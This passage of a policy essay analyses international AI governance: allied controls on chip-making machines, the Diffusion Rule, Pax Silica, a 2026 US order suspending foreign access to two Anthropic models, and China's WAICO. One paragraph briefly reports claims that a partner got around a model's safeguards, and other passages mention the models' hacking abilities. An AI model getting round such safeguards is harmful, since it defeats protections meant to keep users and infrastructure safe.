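A better defence of the coalition is that it could do some good without outsiders. The United States alone has most of the world's AI compute, so shared safety tests among democracies would apply to most frontier laboratories. But democracies could get that benefit by adopting the tests without denying anything to China.

Amodei's case for denial rests on power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and does not want an authoritarian government to have that advantage. For someone who shares that fear, admitting China would defeat the purpose. Ryan is mainly concerned with accidents and misuse, and excluding a major developer seriously weakens efforts to prevent them. People who share both concerns have to decide which is more urgent, and neither essay addresses how much extra risk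 of an accident is worth accepting to keep a rival behind.

Ryan acknowledges that his alternative also has a problem. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty open to all states, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that work on AI should start early. But a decade of talks is a very long time when open-weight models trail the leading models by months, and the convention's wide membership did not stop the United States from ending the effort.

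The nuclear precedent also supports his argument less than he suggests. Moscow and Washington worked out much of the NPT between themselves before other governments joined the bargaining, and seven suppliers wrote the London guidelines in private. Both efforts included the main rival, which a coalition of democracies would exclude. Admitting China would largely answer Ryan's objection about verification, because most of the frontier laboratories outside the democracies are Chinese. It would do little for countries with no laboratories, because two powerful governments would write their rules instead of one.

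## What groups led by the United States have done on AI

No government has adopted any of these designs, but the United States has tried parts of several. Since 2022 it has got two allies to match its controls on chip-making machines, ranked other countries by how many chips they could buy, and gathered 25 signatories for a declaration on AI supply chains. In June 2026 it cut those partners off from two American models.

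### Allied controls on chip-making machines

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes these controls as unilateral and extraterritorial. American companies such as Applied Materials could no longer supply China's advanced chip factories, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still sell most of their machines there.

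The United States asked Japan and the Netherlands to close the gap. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. In July Japan began to require licences to export 23 kinds of chip-making equipment. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better immersion machines, which print circuits by shining deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. Neither measure named China. ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, had been off limits to China since 2019.

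This is the closest thing to a supplier regime for AI hardware so far. All three governments had rules in place within eleven months, which is fast compared with the existing regimes. Only those three governments had to agree, and Russia had no veto.

But the three published neither a common control list nor a no-undercut rule, and the American controls remained the strictest. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to some older ASML machines that Dutch law did not restrict. The Netherlands took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024. It regained the decision over ASML's exports, but only because it had adopted the American position.

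Also in September 2024, BIS introduced a licence exception for countries with matching controls. Exporters can send certain chip-making and quantum computing items to a country without a licence if BIS judges that the country controls the same items as strictly. BIS offered a similar bargain that December, when it extended its controls to many more machines made abroad but exempted those shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries.

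Both rules let a state earn a benefit by adopting a standard, as the economic models recommend. The benefit of the September exception is probably small, since BIS would have approved most exports to such countries anyway. The December exemption was worth more, because it left allied governments in charge of their own companies' sales.

### The MATCH Act

Many members of Congress think the allies still do too little. In April 2026, a House committee on China reported that the country was still the world's largest market for chip-making machines, according to a Shenzhen trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). The committee found that China was buying older models from ASML and Applied Materials and using gaps in the maintenance rules to keep restricted machines running and even upgrade them.

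The MATCH Act is one of the six bills the committee recommended. It would have the State Department first ask allies to adopt the same controls as the United States. It would also directly require ASML and Tokyo Electron to follow the restrictions that bind American companies. The bill would cover ASML's immersion machines throughout China, along with equipment for factories run by companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. ASML would need a licence even to repair machines in those factories.

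The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. It still had to pass the full House and the Senate, where members of both parties had introduced a companion version. The Shenzhen bulletin predicted that the Netherlands and Japan would lobby against the bill.

The bill would spread the burden more evenly by imposing it on foreign toolmakers too. American toolmakers have lost Chinese customers since 2022, and they can reasonably complain when foreign competitors keep theirs. But the American memory chip company Micron helped draft the bill and lobbied for it, and two of the bill's targets, CXMT and YMTC, are Micron's Chinese competitors. A Dutch official could fairly ask whether ASML would be giving up sales to protect security or to benefit Micron.

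This kind of pressure may work faster than persuasion. But it depends on foreign machines containing American parts or technology, and it gives the makers of those machines a reason to stop using them.

### Three tiers of countries

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, also known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. According to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025), exporters could supply advanced chips without a licence only to 18 allies. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Japan, South Korea, Australia and much of western Europe among them. Countries under an arms embargo, including China, could get almost nothing, and every other country got a quota.

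The standard quota allowed about 50,000 H100 chips per country up to 2027. A government could double its quota by signing a technology security agreement with the United States.

As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, the rule's control on closed model weights would have applied to some weights trained outside the United States if the developer used chips made with American technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could have moved their weights fairly freely, except to states under an arms embargo.

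On paper, this was the most club-like policy that any government has tried for AI. It offered a valuable benefit, listed the insiders, and gave countries in the middle group a way to improve their terms. But the United States wrote the list alone. The middle group included Israel, Singapore, India and 17 of the EU's 27 members, even though those 17 share a single market with the other ten. Woodward and Rogoyski report strong criticism, some of it from allies in that group.

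In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the framework before its main obligations took effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule had "stifled American innovation". According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule rather than formally withdrawing it. It did not replace the framework.

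The rule lasted four months. A government that had tightened its own export law to earn a bigger quota would have got nothing in return. Members of a supplier regime can also change their positions, but the consensus requirement stops any one of them from rewriting the guidelines alone.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration then began recruiting partners. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and the minerals and energy they need. ITIF (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Carnegie Endowment calls Pax Silica a "volte-face" from the Diffusion Framework, because the initiative aims to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and has so far attached no licensing requirement.

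According to Tanner and colleagues, ten more partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The new partners were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. ITIF counted 25 partners by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, which avoided the question of whether it could sign as a state, much as Taiwan's three-way agreement on nuclear inspections does.

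Pax Silica grew quickly because joining requires little of states. Its declaration is not binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats it mainly as a signal because it introduces no new policy on chips. Like the G7's Climate Club, Pax Silica has many members but weak commitments.

Pax Silica imposes no safety obligations. Its stated aims are reliable supply chains, trustworthy systems and economic value (The National, 2026). The aim of trustworthy systems is the closest to safety, but signatories do not have to test models, report accidents or limit training runs to show that their systems are trustworthy.

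The initiative's other statement on AI, which the United States and 34 other countries signed at the June summit, leans the opposite way. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This statement also lacks legal force, so a government that signed it could still regulate frontier AI. But if Pax Silica later became a club with real benefits, its members would already have stated a preference for fewer rules.

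The small Pax Fund, which Tanner and colleagues describe, reuses money that Congress provided for international chip security. The State Department planned three grants of between $1 million and $50 million. The first project is a system for certifying where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from, so that trusted shipments can pass through ports faster. Panama's ports and customs service will test it, and other members may follow. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the proposed fund at $250 million and raises doubts about how the government will finance and monitor it.

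This project may be the most useful part of Pax Silica for governing AI, although its main purpose is to speed up trade. Belfield's registry would need a shared record of where chips go, and such a record could also expose the kind of smuggling that Malaysian and Chinese trade records suggest.

In November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Its ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They want to stop unauthorised transfers and misuse of sensitive technology. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

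Working groups on unauthorised transfers could grow into something like a supplier regime, in which members share information about suspicious buyers. But the group's membership is a weakness because the Netherlands, the EU and Taiwan did not sign, which leaves out the home governments of ASML and TSMC. Less than two years earlier, the Diffusion Framework would have capped chip imports by five of the ten members (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates).

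### The order of 12 June 2026

Pax Silica offers its members American technology, but events in June 2026 raised doubts about how secure that offer was. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. The order let developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models.

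It did so with an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company for a particular export and takes effect at once, without public consultation. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mythos has strong hacking abilities, and Fable is the version Anthropic made for the public, with added safeguards. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees there.

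Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what prompted the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and mostly amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

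Tech Policy Press mentions a third explanation, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but this rests on a single source. Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was proportionate without the evidence the government saw, and allied governments did not have that evidence either.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, and applied it to every foreigner. It also treated answering a foreign user's questions as an export. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power. On 23 June an Anthropic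 customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### How access came back

On 26 June, Commerce loosened the order to let Anthropic supply Mythos without a licence to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees. Fable remained offline. The list had around 100 "trusted partners", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). They were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. In the letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

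Four days later Lutnick revoked the licence requirement for both models. According to the July issue of the bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Unlike Pax Silica, the order produced promises about safety, but one company made them to one government, under pressure and in private correspondence. Another developer could not have learned from the order what it had to do to avoid the same treatment.

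Some people suspected that the order was political. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the ban, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But OpenAI, at the government's request, also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners whose names it had shared with the government, which a grudge against Anthropic would not explain. Sam Altman objected to the government choosing companies' customers.

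### Allies without a guarantee

The order came as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, quotes Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman: "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." The Commission accepted that dangerous models might need controls, but it did not accept that the controls should treat allies like everyone else.

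The EU joined Pax Silica at the summit of 25 and 26 June, although it still had no access to either model. Britain had also lost access, even though it was a founding member and its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Membership therefore gave no protection against the leading supplier, but the EU's decision to join is understandable because it needed chips both before and after the order.

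At the G7 summit in Évian, President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reports that he warned American companies they could lose value if they switched off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes his attempt to get Anthropic's models to Europe through trusted partners.

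In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2026) also announced a more lasting project, a platform on which a number of democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about cyber security. Ministers were to finish the work in September. The platform is close to the safety half of the coalition that Amodei had asked for, and it would give allies some say before the next order. However, it was still only an intention. The G7 leaders adopted nine written statements at Évian, including one on children's safety online, but none dealt with frontier models.

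Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems for tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so despite being an American ally, because no assurance from Washington could be entirely credible.

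The comparison with satellite systems explains why allies want alternatives, but it makes building those alternatives look easier than it is. A satellite system stays useful for many years, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months, and the cost of replacing it keeps rising. Very few countries could pay for a new model every year, even though most could pay for one good one.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a mixture of cheaper protections. Countries could negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool their efforts with neighbours. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a country already holds, and being a few months behind the leading models is tolerable for most purposes. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict future releases. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let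 the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that the ban may push countries towards Chinese AI anyway.

A guarantee of access would be the most direct answer, and it is what a proper club would offer. It would be worth little unless it bound the next American administration as well as this one and limited the discretion that Lutnick kept for himself. The Diffusion Framework lasted four months, so an allied government would be unwise to rely on a declaration. The United States could instead pass a law that gave partners notice, published criteria and a right of appeal.

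Washington had reasons to want the freedom to act on its own. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, giving partners two weeks' notice could give an attacker two weeks to exploit those flaws. An agreement could allow emergency suspensions but require the government to show allies its evidence within days. Scher and colleagues' draft limits emergency orders in a similar way.

### Where American controls are heading

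Since then the United States has tightened its chip controls, again mostly by itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule on remote access, although BIS issued it. The rule appeared days before President Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. On 23 November Commerce also blacklisted seven entities in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

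Singapore helped to found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, yet in the same month the United States began requiring a licence for chip exports to the country. The requirement may well be justified, given the suspicions about Megaspeed. But a supplier group would normally ask a member to police its own companies first, and this group has no procedure for doing so.

According to the April issue of the Shenzhen bulletin, BIS's budget request for 2027 would also raise its spending by almost 85 percent to $450 million, pay for 290 more enforcement agents and double the number of export control officers overseas. If Congress agrees, the United States will do more of the enforcement abroad itself and depend less on its partners' customs services.

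Rhodium Group describes two directions for US policy. In the first, the United States bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 chips. Rhodium Group then estimates what the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies would be.

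| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement keeps the American lead larger in every column. By 2030, it raises the lead from 5 times to 17 if China's own production grows slowly, but only from 3 times to 5 if it grows fast. These are scenarios rather than forecasts. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two enforcement scenarios is most likely, because rivalries in the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation will keep the government from committing to either.

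The growth of China's chip production depends partly on the machines its factories can buy and maintain, many of which come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States can decide alone who rents its chips, but it needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to help hold back Chinese chip-making. This gives those two governments more bargaining power than they have used so far. They could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to American AI models in return for stricter controls on their machines.

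## What China says against exclusive groups, and how states have voted

The Netherlands and Japan can bargain with the United States because their companies make machines it needs. Most governments have nothing comparable to offer. Since 2023 China has presented itself as an advocate for these governments, arguing that a few states should not close off AI to the rest. It had already made much the same argument about other technologies.

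### From the 2023 initiative to the 2026 white paper

In October 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which President Xi Jinping had proposed. The ministry opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It wanted every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and it supported talks within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

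This wording condemns groups that form to hold others back, so it would not obviously apply to a few states that agreed to restrain their own laboratories. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* interprets the initiative partly as a way to protect China's access to AI. That is plausible, since the American chip controls, which mainly targeted China, were a year old by then.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released at a conference in Shanghai that July, does not explicitly oppose exclusive groups. It comes closest with a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which implies that governments may hold back sensitive technology. The tone is probably milder because China was looking for partners at the conference. Weeks earlier, Xinmin Weekly (2025) had carried a Commerce Ministry statement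 about American guidance against using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world. The ministry called the guidance unilateral bullying and said it deprived other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI.

*More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper published in June by China's State Council Information Office, repeats all these accusations. It accuses certain countries of ganging up in "exclusive groups and blocs" and building "small yards with high walls", a play on the Biden administration's description of its chip controls as a small yard with a high fence. It says that "exclusive governing clubs" are losing their foundation.

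The Foreign Ministry's answers to journalists vary more. When a reporter asked on 12 December 2025 about a new American supply-chain pact, evidently Pax Silica, the spokesman replied only that the parties should respect market principles and keep supply chains stable (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 12, 2025*). Twelve days later, according to CGTN (2025), China's Taiwan affairs office was much harsher about Taiwan's part in the launch and dismissed the idea of a "democratic supply chain".

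In February 2026 China's Foreign Ministry attacked the rules of "small circles" in response to an American alliance on minerals, according to Xinhua's *China slams 'small circles' rules disrupting int'l economic, trade order* (2026). In July, according to *Chinesisches Außenministerium* (2026), it answered a question about American spending to counter Chinese influence abroad by saying that China always rejects closed, exclusive small groups. The ministry responds this way to almost any American coalition, so these statements are little evidence of what China would accept on AI.

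ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) describes an exchange in August. In a draft letter, the State Department urged the signatories of its June statement on AI to "choose deliberately" and warned that they would probably lose their place in the American coalition if they joined China's rival framework. China's Foreign Ministry replied that every country has the right to choose its partners. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that in September the ministry also dismissed as fearmongering Amodei's call to keep restricting chip sales to China.

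### Unfairness, fragmentation and pretext

These texts combine separate complaints, and some of them are better founded than others.

One of China's objections is that exclusion is unfair. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" and asked for more help for developing countries. A country that can't buy chips loses something valuable through no fault of its own. But China does not support equal access to every dangerous technology. It defends the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it keeps nuclear weapons and most other states agree to do without them. That policy implies that unequal access to AI could also be justified if some systems are dangerous enough.

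China also complains that exclusive groups fragment the rules. The white paper objects to "parallel systems" and calls for countries to unite under a single set of rules. The State Department's draft letter supports this complaint, since in it the department asked governments to give up one framework as a condition of staying in another. But China has added to the fragmentation by founding the rival framework. The worst result for safety would be a developer releasing a model under one group's tests after it had failed the other's.

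China complains that the United States uses security as a pretext for keeping its lead. Xi asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The American rule on H200 chips gives him some support, because it protects supply to American customers. But the order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 affected allies and an American company, which is hard to explain as an effort to protect the American lead. The danger can also be real even if a government uses it to serve its industry, and Chinese officials take it seriously. Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, noted that some models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure.

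China is open to the same suspicion. When the G7 was preparing an alliance on critical minerals, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman told it to stop imposing the "self-made rules of a group". In the same answer, reported by The Express Tribune, he defended China's own export controls as contributing to world peace and non-proliferation.

It matters which complaint a government has in mind, because each calls for a different remedy:

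| Complaint | What would answer it | Would admitting China be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion is unfair | A say in the rules, or a share of the benefits, for states outside | For China, but not for most other states |
| Exclusion fragments the rules | Common standards that both powers apply | Largely, if both powers kept to them |
| Security is a pretext | Published safety criteria that any buyer could meet | Only if members also published such criteria |

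### The 2021 vote on peaceful uses

China brought an earlier version of this argument to the United Nations in 2021, a year before the American chip controls. Its draft resolution was the first arms control measure it had proposed there in thirty years, according to *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021).

The General Assembly's resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) is about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and never mentions AI. In it, the Assembly recognised an "inalienable right" of all states to exchange equipment, materials and technology for peaceful purposes, and noted with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persisted. It wanted control arrangements to be transparent, "open to participation by all States", and free of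 restrictions on peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back within a year.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind have no legal force. This one also leaves out the hardest question in export control, which is how to tell a peaceful buyer from a weapons programme when both order the same goods.

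The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, and 30 of the 193 members did not vote. The resolution won about 60 percent of the votes cast for or against, but only 40 percent of all members voted for it. An official account, *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), lists 27 sponsors, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

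The result shows that resentment of supplier controls extends well beyond China, but not that most states share it. More than 110 states opposed the resolution, abstained or stayed away, although it promised developing countries easier access to technology. Some of them may have agreed with the text but not wanted to side with China against the United States, and some supporters may have voted for it because they did want to side with China.

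China and Russia, both sponsors, belonged to supplier regimes themselves. China had also kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group because India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a group that requires its members to sign a treaty is not literally open to all states.

The Assembly returned to the subject in December 2022 with a second resolution under the same title. The supplier regimes kept their rules throughout.

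### A resolution that nobody opposed

China's 2024 resolution on international cooperation in AI "capacity-building" met less opposition. Capacity-building includes training people and helping poorer countries use the technology. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, meaning that no state asked for a vote. Chinese officials cite it often. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, for example, the spokesman offered it as evidence that China works through the UN.

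The results differed because the 2021 resolution criticised controls that many governments were operating, whereas the 2024 resolution asked for cooperation and left each government to decide how much to offer. Consensus on capacity-building is therefore weak evidence that the Assembly could agree on limits for frontier AI. But it suggests that a small club could easily offer training, testing facilities and access to safe models. These would answer part of the complaint about unfairness, and no government has objected to them in principle.

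### Chinese support for joint work on extreme risks

Some Chinese analysts share the official criticism of small groups but are also interested in working directly with the United States. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a comparison of the two countries' approaches by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute. The institute favours Chinese openness over American "exclusive small-multilateral mechanisms", but it considers cooperation feasible in six areas. These include aligning civilian technical standards and jointly governing extremely risky AI, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

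This is much more modest than asking Washington and Beijing to write rules for everyone, and the institute's list is easier to draw up than a system for checking compliance. But the list separates the dangers that the two powers might manage together from the trade in chips and models, where the institute sees them as opponents, a distinction that official speeches usually don't make.

Researchers at Tsinghua and Fudan universities discussed the prospects for practical US–China cooperation in a July 2026 podcast, Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). They placed that cooperation within China's new AI organization, which would make it easier to reconcile with the official preference for broad membership.

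Xi's speech may have given such researchers more freedom. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contains his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. She doubts he means quite what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase, since Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control and a preference for domestic technology. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group suggests that AI safety may be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests are beginning to overlap.

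### Who bears the risk, and who can act in time

The legitimacy objection is weakest when outsiders lose only the chance to buy something. A state that makes chips has no general duty to sell them to everyone, and most buyers can still rent compute or download a model.

The objection is much stronger when a club's decisions expose outsiders to danger. Suppose the United States and China agreed on how much risk their laboratories could take, and set the limit too high. The two countries produce well under half of world output, so if the damage from an accident were proportional to output, most of it would fall on countries that had no part in setting the limit. Most of those countries have no frontier AI, so they couldn't protect themselves by declining to build it.

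Admitting China would therefore remove the most vocal critic of exclusive groups without answering the strongest criticism of them. China says it speaks for the developing world, and the white paper rejects governance by "a select few developed nations". Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thinks China's claim to be a developing country is increasingly strained.

Defenders of open bodies have to explain how those bodies would act in time. The white paper concedes that multilateral agendas are often "discussed but undecided", and blames countries that refuse to meet their obligations. That may be fair, but a body open to all has to include those countries. Xi wants a framework based on consensus, and wants it "at an early date". On peaceful uses, the General Assembly took about a year to request a report and pass a second resolution. Open-weight models usually match a new frontier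 model in less time than that.

China itself does not always wait for every state to take part. It has a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council. In November 2023, shortly after publishing its initiative, it signed a declaration at Britain's AI summit while calling for universal participation, according to Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*. Fortune (2026) reports that China also agreed to a dialogue on AI with the United States after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

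The Security Council suggests one way to combine speed with consent. Every UN member accepted the Council's powers when it joined, so a small group can act quickly with authority the others have already granted. States could similarly empower a small AI body to order an emergency halt. But if its leading members had vetoes, as the Council's permanent members do, the body might fail to act against a dangerous American or Chinese training run.

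China has also promoted an agreement among a few states on a catastrophic risk. In the white paper, it takes credit for a joint statement in which the five nuclear-weapon states affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement is a modest precedent because it has no inspections or penalties. But it concerned the five states' own weapons, and China did not object to the size of the group. China would find it hard to condemn a club of AI powers in the terms it has used since 2023 if the club started by limiting its members' own laboratories. If the club started by denying chips to other states, China would probably want a treaty open to all states to set the conditions first, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear exports.

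## The World AI Cooperation Organization as a rival venue

States could negotiate such a treaty in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in Shanghai in July 2026. WAICO is the rival framework that the State Department warned its partners about. China invites other states to join, but nothing the founders have announced would limit what a member may build, buy or sell.

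### From a speech to 38 founding members

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that he wanted countries to work together so that AI would be developed for the good of all. President Xi promoted the plan that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea.

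According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), preparations were speeding up by 17 June 2026, when Chinese officials presented their white paper on global governance. Five days earlier, the United States had issued an order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. That order gave other governments a new reason to consider China's plan, which had been announced almost a year before the order.

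Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six signed through their diplomats in Beijing.

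By November China counted 38 founding members. The original 29 and the eight late signatures add up to 38 only if China is counted separately. Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) includes China in the 29. If so, one more state must have signed with less publicity.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first state to do so and that the ratification showed its commitment to the preparations for the organization (Xinhua, 9 November). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news outlet, reports that Russia's foreign ministry has to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined. WAICO had 38 founding members in November but was still being set up.

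### What the founders have disclosed

The fullest official summary of the agreement is in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' report on the signing ceremony (2026). It describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. The organization is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

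RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists three objectives for WAICO: more international cooperation, wider access to AI technology and services, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source development.

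Neither summary covers WAICO's organs, voting rules or budget, or how many states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Neither mentions frontier models, training runs, compute or inspections. The agreement itself may deal with some of these subjects, but China wants credit for taking AI safety seriously, so its Foreign Ministry would probably have mentioned any binding rules on dangerous models.

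The voting rule will largely determine how far China can control the organization. If each of the 38 members has one vote and a simple majority decides, China would need 19 others to agree with it. Under a consensus rule, China could block any decision, but so could any other member, such as Iran or Dominica. A government that pays most of an organization's budget can also influence its work, even with only one vote.

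### Who joined

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) gives the regional make-up of the first signatories, and Qianlong lists the states that signed two weeks later.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 12 states, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10 states | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
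| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

The July figures add up to 28, so AsiaOne probably left China out of the Asian total.

Thirty-eight states is about a fifth of the UN's membership and about half the number that voted for China's 2021 resolution on peaceful uses. At least five of that resolution's sponsors have joined WAICO: China, Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Kazakhstan. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the Shanghai conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments were therefore willing to attend but not to sign, at least at first.

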